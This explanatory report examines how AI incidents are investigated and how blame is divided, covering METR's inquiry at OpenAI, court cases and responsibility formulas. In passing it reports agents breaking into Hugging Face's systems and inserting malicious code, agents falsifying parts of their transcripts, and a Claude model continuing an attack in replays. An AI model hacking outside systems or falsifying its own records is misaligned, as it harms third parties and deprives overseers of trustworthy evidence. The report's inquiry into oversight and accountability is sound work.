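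The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore worked mainly with one type of record in the table, activity logs. None of their questions covered what managers knew or decided, so the inquiry could not determine whether OpenAI's managers were at fault.

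OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and then about 200 more. The full contents of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day of the first visit, which was supposed to be the only one. After that visit, the investigators told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions.

On their second visit, the investigators checked how much was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. With these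 transcripts, the investigators traced 99 of another 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a name appearing all over the message board referred to a phase of a project. They learned from the fuller data that it usually referred to an agent that was assigning work to many of the others. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, it would have missed one of the main organisers of the agents' activity.

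The investigators still had two gaps in their evidence. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and although the cases the investigators found were obvious tests, they could not rule out subtler falsifications. They also could not run the research model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Storing a model this way preserves evidence only if investigators can eventually use it. Without access, they could not replay the incident with that model in the way the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5.

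### An AI model as the investigators' assistant

The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, and could not read them all in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 automated searches of the transcripts for important behaviour, but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of those searches.

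The assistants made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems without making clear that the act was deceptive. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

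The investigators noticed no lies, but could not rule out that the model assisting them had deliberately misled them. Reading the agents' messages might have made it more likely to favor the agents. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, though different models can miss the same things. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and selected transcript excerpts, so their main findings do not depend solely on the assistants' reports.

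### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics object that OpenAI controlled too much of an inquiry into its own conduct. It set the period, had to agree to the questions, supplied the data and computing resources, and could redact any information that wasn't already public. It could also decline to invite the same investigators back after the next incident. They argue that the company got credit for an independent investigation without having its decisions independently investigated.

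METR's own account supports part of this criticism. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also limited the public version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, when the private version had more than 100, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used.

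The investigators stand by their substantive claims and write that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they point out. They also describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. It invited them back twice when it could have published their weaker first version, and it supplied the data that filled the gap they had found. They argue that AI gave them a far better understanding than they could have reached without it in the time they had.

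This is a good defence of what they published, especially the findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but it doesn't address the objection about what they weren't allowed to examine. The report gives a reliable broad picture of what the agents did, but its lack of criticism of OpenAI's managers isn't evidence that the managers acted well.

METR had asked for much more in a proposal published in July, before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst incidents. Those researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part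 of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it interviewed nine researchers and eventually got most of the relevant transcripts.

### How air-accident investigators work

Air-accident investigators can open an inquiry without being invited. The NTSB, the US board that investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, has been independent of the transport department since 1975. It can take custody of wreckage and subpoena documents and testimony. Aviation rules also require airliners to carry recorders for flight data and cockpit sound, so the most important evidence is captured before anyone knows there will be an inquiry.

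The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But the board controls the inquiry and writes the conclusions, and it bars the companies' lawyers and insurers from taking part. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal car crash for releasing information without its approval, although Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company could restrict what the investigators published.

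Aviation also has a method, called HFACS, for looking beyond the last mistake. Ezell and colleagues describe how it sorts the human causes of an accident into four levels: the organisation's practices, poor supervision, the conditions that made an error likely, and the unsafe act itself. Their framework borrows the idea of a chain of causes, but its three categories centre on the AI agent and its surroundings. Investigators assigning blame would have to add the upper levels of HFACS, which cover managers' decisions.

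Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. People who sue for damages in the US can generally use the factual reports that NTSB investigators write, but the law keeps the agency's conclusions out of these lawsuits, so the people suing have to prove in court who was liable.

### Should AI inquiries separate safety from liability?

The main argument for separation is that people speak more freely when their answers cannot be used against them. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, and only they can fully explain why. If they expect a lawsuit, their lawyers will probably advise them to say as little as possible. Charnock and colleagues add that sharing board minutes or incident reports with safety evaluators can expose those documents to compelled disclosure, which gives a developer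 a reason to withhold them.

Aviation safety inquiries can leave liability aside because regulators can punish airlines and courts can gather their own evidence. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI developer may be the only organisation that knows an incident happened. For now, a court is often the only body that can force the developer to hand over internal messages. California's lawsuit could obtain the on-call notes that METR had no right to see under its agreement. If a safety inquiry sealed those notes, the people harmed might lose their best evidence.

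An inquiry aimed only at prevention would also leave out part of what the public wants to know. It might find that better monitoring would have stopped the agents, but not judge whether managers should have provided it. The Chilcot inquiry on Iraq judged conduct in this way but left the legality of the war to a court.

A partial separation along American lines would therefore suit AI best. Courts could not use the safety inquiry's interviews or conclusions, but they would still have access to the underlying logs, reports and minutes. Anyone who destroyed or falsified records would lose the protection. This would reassure developers less than complete secrecy, but it would encourage staff to talk without letting anyone use the inquiry to hide documents.

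### What the law requires companies to report

None of the main laws gives an outside investigator all the records in the table.

| Law | Main duty | Limit for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short description is enough |
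| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A report this early will contain few settled facts |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the law | Audits follow a calendar, not incidents |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Track, document and report serious incidents | Reports go to the authorities |
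| EU rules for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Cover the system better than the decisions about it |

Under California's law, an incident report covers the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Many incidents will not qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face does not qualify.

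The Illinois audits could examine a company's decisions more closely. To check whether a developer followed its published safety framework, an auditor might need to read the developer's test results and release records. But the developer hires the auditor, and a compliance audit may not show whether the framework was any good.

The EU comes closest to asking for an explanation of failures. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers may choose to sign, calls for them to describe the chain of events and analyze the root causes. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not described how to conduct such an analysis or what information to base it on. The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test models. The closest AI equivalent to preserving wreckage after a crash is the AI Act's rule that providers of high-risk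 systems must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

None of these laws specifically requires a developer to keep drafts of a test report or a record of who read the final version. Yet investigators often need those records to tell an evaluator's error from a developer's. US courts already expect companies that anticipate a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence. Legislators could extend that duty to any serious AI incident, starting when staff discover it. This would cost far less than storing every message indefinitely.

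### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose placing outside evaluators inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. In these embedded assessments, evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues count the inquiry at OpenAI as another early example. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to a continuing arrangement.

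The proposal addresses several of the problems METR encountered. The developer and evaluators would agree on access in advance, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board and, as the oversight system matured, to a government body if the developer still did nothing.

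Evaluators who sat in on release meetings would help investigators assign blame mainly because they could record what managers knew at the time. They would write their notes before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not affect them. If an evaluator had been studying OpenAI's alerts in June 2026, investigators might now have an outsider's record of why staff let the hacking test continue.

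Companies could still keep evaluators away from the most revealing discussions. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to share their hosts' assumptions. Sherman Kent had a similar fear about analysts who worked too closely with policymakers. The proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, so it would provide little evidence about a hospital that ignored the instructions it was given.

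An embedded evaluator can also share responsibility for a failure. If the evaluator saw the same alert as the company's staff and raised no concern, an inquiry would have to examine that decision too. The evaluator would then be a valuable witness but a poor choice to lead the investigation.

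## How is blame divided when several parties erred?

Good records may show that the evaluator, the developer and the deployer each made a mistake that contributed to the same harm. A safety inquiry can list those mistakes without assigning each party a share of the blame. The NTSB, for example, ranked the causes of the Uber crash but gave nobody a percentage. A court must also decide how much each party pays.

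### Why the counterfactual test gives no shares

The counterfactual test gives only a yes or a no for each party, so it can't show that one contributed more than another. Where each party's work is a separate safeguard, the answer is often yes for all of them. Suppose the evaluator of the hospital's chatbot buried its finding about children's doses, the developer didn't ask about it, and the hospital had no pharmacist checking children's medicines. If any one of the three had acted properly, the child would have been safe.

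The test can also leave no one to blame, for example when the evaluator never checked children's doses and the developer's managers had already decided to ignore the evaluator's results.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the same problem with an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters could have changed the result by switching sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote contributed.

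They solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given party. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of such changes. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0, so each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

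| How the errors combined | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each party's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three parties could have prevented the harm | 0 | 1 |
| Two errors were each enough to cause the harm | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three errors were each enough to cause the harm | 2 | 1/3 |

The evaluator that skipped the test and the managers who had already decided to ignore its result each score 1/2. If the managers had been willing to act on a good report, the injury would have depended on the evaluator, so only one other change is needed to make the evaluator's error decisive. The same reasoning applies to the managers. Lawyers use a similar idea, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Halpern (2014) compares the two approaches in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

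These scores can't serve as shares of the damages. If three parties could each have prevented the harm, each scores 1, for a total of 3. Scaling the scores to add up to 100% would give each party a third, even if one made a small slip and another hid evidence. When several errors were each enough to cause the harm, every extra error lowers everyone's score, so a developer could lower its own score by working with careless partners.

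The score can also depend on which hypothetical scenarios the investigator allows. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy scores 0, although he threw just as accurately. Suzy scores 1 if the investigator allows a scenario in which Billy's rock misses, but 1/2 if the investigator must assume that Billy never misses.

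### Allowing for what each party knew

Degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what a party knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, the degree of blame. It is a party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

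Suppose a developer omits a warning about children's doses from its instructions. It hasn't read the evaluator's report, which would have made it much more worried.

| Situation | Developer's responsibility | Probability, on what it believed | Probability, had it read the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is safe | 0 | 70% | 10% |
| The advice is dangerous, and the hospital would heed a warning | 1 | 20% | 60% |
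| The advice is dangerous, and the hospital would ignore a warning | 1/2 | 10% | 30% |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |

The developer's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.25, based on what it actually believed, and three times as high based on what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over which state of knowledge matters, and that some use what a person knew after the event. Hindsight bias is a good reason to reject using knowledge gained after the event. Using only actual beliefs would reward a company for leaving reports unread, so what it should have known is the better basis for judging carelessness.

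A party can have a low degree of blame for an unreasonable decision, because the measure does not account for how bad the harm would be. If a developer knowingly releases a model with a 10% risk of causing harm, its degree of blame can be no more than 0.1. But if releasing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as needlessly blocking a safe one, the developer should have blocked the model at any risk above about 5%. Chockler and Halpern also leave out a party's intentions and the alternatives it had, and they accept that moral judgements need both.

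### How courts divide the damages

US juries usually divide fault by percentage, without a formula. The American Law Institute, whose legal summaries courts often follow, advises juries to consider how each person's conduct created a risk, what the person knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. A jury could therefore find that three parties were all necessary causes and assign them 10%, 60% and 30% of the fault.

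Under comparative negligence, a victim's own share of the fault reduces the damages. Courts in some states are harsher and award nothing to a victim who was at all at fault, or whose share of the fault reached 50% or 51%.

Another rule determines who bears the loss if one defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim and defendant A are each 1% at fault and defendant B is 98% at fault. A pays $1,000 under several liability but may have to pay $99,000 under joint and several liability.

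When one party at fault cannot pay, some courts divide its share among the others. In one California case, the insolvent party's share went to two others in proportion to their fault, raising their shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. A hospital or software company might likewise have to take on a larger share if the hacker who misused its AI system had no money.

Dividing fault between a company and its staff makes little difference to the victim, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' mistakes. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold for holding the employer jointly and severally liable. If a jury separately faulted a developer and its in-house testers, the developer would likewise be liable for both shares.

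Few laws specify how to divide blame along an AI supply chain. A 2026 Colorado law divides it between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases. Elsewhere, companies can settle the split by contract.

### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was injured.

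Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Jurors can assign a share of fault to someone who isn't in court, which lowers the amount a remaining defendant owes.

The jury put the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owes 33% of that, about $19.5 million, plus $23.1 million for Angulo's injuries. Its total is $42.6 million out of losses of about $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. In a state that kept it, the victims could have pursued Tesla for most of the remaining $86 million, minus what McGee had paid them.

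The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. They make up more than four-fifths of the judgment, so the 33% figure is a poor guide to what Tesla would pay.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of that limit would depend on which compensatory figure the court used, since three times Tesla's share would be about $128 million, while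 three times the victims' total losses would be more than the jury awarded.

*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) presents business groups' broader case for Tesla. The victims had argued that the car should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The brief replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups add that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for things that aren't there, and that large verdicts discourage companies from introducing safety technology.

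The point about the accelerator strongly supports giving McGee the larger share, as the jury did. The argument from custom is weaker, because Cadillac had offered a system with both a driver-facing camera and road restrictions since 2017. That year the NTSB, after an earlier fatal crash, recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla therefore had a specific warning about one of the missing features 19 months before the Key Largo crash.

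It also helped the victims that they were bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the cars' drivers. If McGee had been hurt and sued Tesla, his 67% share of the blame would have cut his damages by two-thirds, and in many states he would have received nothing.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software and other products released after 9 December 2026. Under it, a victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

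A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or markets it under their own name or trademark. Someone who develops a product for their own use also counts. The maker of a component is liable too if the component made the whole product defective, so a model's developer could be liable alongside the company that built a chatbot on it. A hospital that only buys a chatbot is not a manufacturer, but it could be one if it commissions the chatbot and puts its own name on it.

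Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a victim has made a plausible case and a court has ordered disclosure.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on disclosure partly offsets AI companies' control over the evidence, because a developer that withholds its test results may lose the case. The rule on broken safety requirements will be less useful at first, since the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

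A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers may rely on this defence because no known test can reveal everything a model can do. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the previous directive, that the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of industry practice, so a developer could not escape liability by showing that its competitors tested just as little.

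Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the victim can recover from them. If a European court found a car defective on facts like those in Benavides, it could make the manufacturer pay the victims' full losses even though the driver was more at fault. The Directive covers deaths, injuries and damage to personal property and data. It does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

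### Can victims sue the evaluator?

The Directive normally doesn't apply to outside evaluators, because they don't make the product. A victim would have to sue the evaluator for negligence under national law and show that it owed them a duty of care.

Courts have been reluctant to let outsiders sue financial auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants approved the books of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on their work. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who relied on its accounts to buy shares.

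Those claimants had lost money, and courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury than from financial loss. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. A child harmed by a chatbot's advice is much more like that passenger than like an investor, though the hospital and the nurse also made decisions between the evaluator's work and the harm.

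The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how far a certifier's duty might extend. PIP, a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors. A German firm, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system, as EU law required. PIP had gone bankrupt, so the certifier was an obvious party to sue. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that the implants might break the rules, the certifier had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

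The Court of Justice's rule would suit AI evaluators quite well. An evaluator would not be liable simply for missing something if a developer had deceived it or it lacked access to the full records, but it might be liable if it saw dangerous answers about children's doses and didn't follow them up. However, TÜV Rheinland had a role defined by law, whereas most AI evaluators have only a contract.

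The main argument against holding evaluators liable is that it would deter testing. Many evaluators are small, and METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI. A single lawsuit over a widespread harm could bankrupt such an organisation, while a company that never offered to test a model would face no such risk. Evaluators might avoid the most dangerous models or fill their reports with disclaimers that are useless to the developer.

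These are good reasons to limit evaluators' liability, but not to remove it. A developer often chooses and pays its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a financial reason to please the developer. An evaluator that can never be sued has little reason to resist that pressure. One compromise would be to hold evaluators liable to injured people only for statements they knew were false and for gross carelessness, such as calling advice reliable without testing it. They would not be liable for honest mistakes or for limits they had clearly disclosed.

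### How people assign blame

The mock-jury study, published in November 2026, tested how ordinary people divide fault. Each of 199 Americans judged two of four stories about harm involving an AI system. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and a third time after learning how their percentages would affect payments.

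About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. When they had to reassign this fault, they gave more to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 cases (73%). That figure overstates the shift of blame to victims and users, because it counts every case in which the deployer did not receive the system's whole share. Many participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Victims or users received more than their proportional share in 27% of cases. One participant had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%. With the system removed, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the deployer's to 30%.

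Participants were better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. They had judged whether each party contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. A party with more yes answers received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% by chance. But when a participant gave identical answers for two parties, their shares of fault were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. A jury's split of 67% for the driver and 33% for Tesla may therefore be good evidence that the driver was more at fault, but poor evidence that he was twice as much at fault.

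Knowing the financial consequences made little difference to how participants divided blame. After learning of a rule with a threshold, they moved a party's share of the blame across the threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 cases in a group that learned of no such rule. None of those who explained the change acknowledged the rule or its effect on the payments, though one wrote that the deployer should be "fined at a higher rate". Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the share that would make it liable for everything.

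The study proposes joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would protect a victim when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. The experiment is also limited because participants judged alone, without the discussion a real jury has, and because none of the stories included an evaluator or a developer separate from the deployer.

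AI experts assign much more responsibility to developers than to members of the public affected by AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models, and similarly high for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected members of the public mostly received 2 or 3.

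The contrast with the mock jurors is less sharp than it looks, because the experts judged who should reduce future risks, while the jurors judged who was at fault for a particular harm. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating could reflect any of the three. A developer may be best placed to prevent a class of accidents and still have done nothing wrong in the one under investigation.

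In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that investigators can learn even from people who blame the machine. If people complain that nobody understands a system, its designers may have explained it poorly. If they complain that staff couldn't overrule it, the organisation using it may have relied on it too heavily. Such complaints are a reasonable source of leads, but the mock-jury results show why an inquiry shouldn't use them to decide who was at fault.

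### Control, intent or recorded contribution?

Some proposals would replace a jury's intuition with a clearer principle, such as giving the largest share of the blame to whoever had the most control over what went wrong. This works well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI trained the agents, designed the test and could stop it. It works less well for the deletion at PocketOS, which several companies could each have prevented. Knowing who had control also establishes only who could have acted, so an investigator still has to ask whether that party had reason to act. And if control alone decided the shares, a developer could reduce its share by releasing a model that anyone can download and giving up the power to correct it.

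*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* instead traces human intentions from the choice of what a system should optimise, through its training and deployment, to the user's request. It would assign more blame to those whose intentions were closer to the specific harm, or who could better foresee it. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every side intends the result, while someone who makes a fair die intends only the range of results. On this view, a developer that designs a chatbot to form intimate attachments can't excuse itself by saying it never chose the words a teenager read.

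This principle suits deliberate design choices better than carelessness. An evaluator that forgets to test children's doses does not intend the omission, and the scheme does not treat evaluators separately. The scheme does cover what a party should have known, but blame then depends mostly on what was foreseeable. The article also concedes that proving each company's share is difficult when one supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it.

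Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would calculate each party's share of the blame from detailed records. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised. A party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Suppose the child's risk of an overdose was 20%, but would have been 10% if the evaluator had acted properly, 8% if the developer had and 2% if the hospital had. Their contributions are then 10, 12 and 18 percentage points. If all three could reasonably have foreseen the harm and no share goes to anyone else, their shares are 25%, 30% and 45%.

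The formula has the same main weakness as the counterfactual test. If two errors were each enough to cause the harm, removing either one leaves the probability of harm unchanged, so the formula counts each party's contribution as zero. Hu and colleagues assign any leftover responsibility to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation. Here, those institutions would bear all the responsibility and the two careless parties would bear none. Chockler and Halpern's method handles the case better because it gives each party a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

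Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe causal contribution directly, though replays and controlled experiments may approximate it. Their experiments show that software can often predict from an AI agent's early steps that its task will fail. Such predictions could help someone stop the agent in time, but they don't measure what each company contributed. When Hu and colleagues link a warning sign to a particular company, they rely on their own judgement of who should have prevented it.

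The UK AI Security Institute's replays come closer to providing the data the formula requires. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run without a prohibition and in 12% of runs with one, so the missing prohibition contributed 88 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the choice of model contributed 100. The formula would assign 47% of the blame to the institute and 53% to Anthropic, provided that both could have foreseen the attack. But Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and it may have recognised the test. A fair comparison would use the safest model Anthropic could reasonably have built by July 2026, and nobody knows how that model would have behaved. The institute's share would rise to half if the formula used effective network controls instead of a prohibition, because those controls would have kept every attack from reaching outsiders.

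When the evidence isn't enough to calculate each party's share of the blame, the law can decide who has to prove what. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US toxic waste cleanup law, under which a polluter that wants to pay only part of the bill generally has to show that the harm can be divided. Applying this rule to AI would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the records. But it would be harsh on a small deployer that had kept few records, and on an outside evaluator that was never allowed to see the developer's records.
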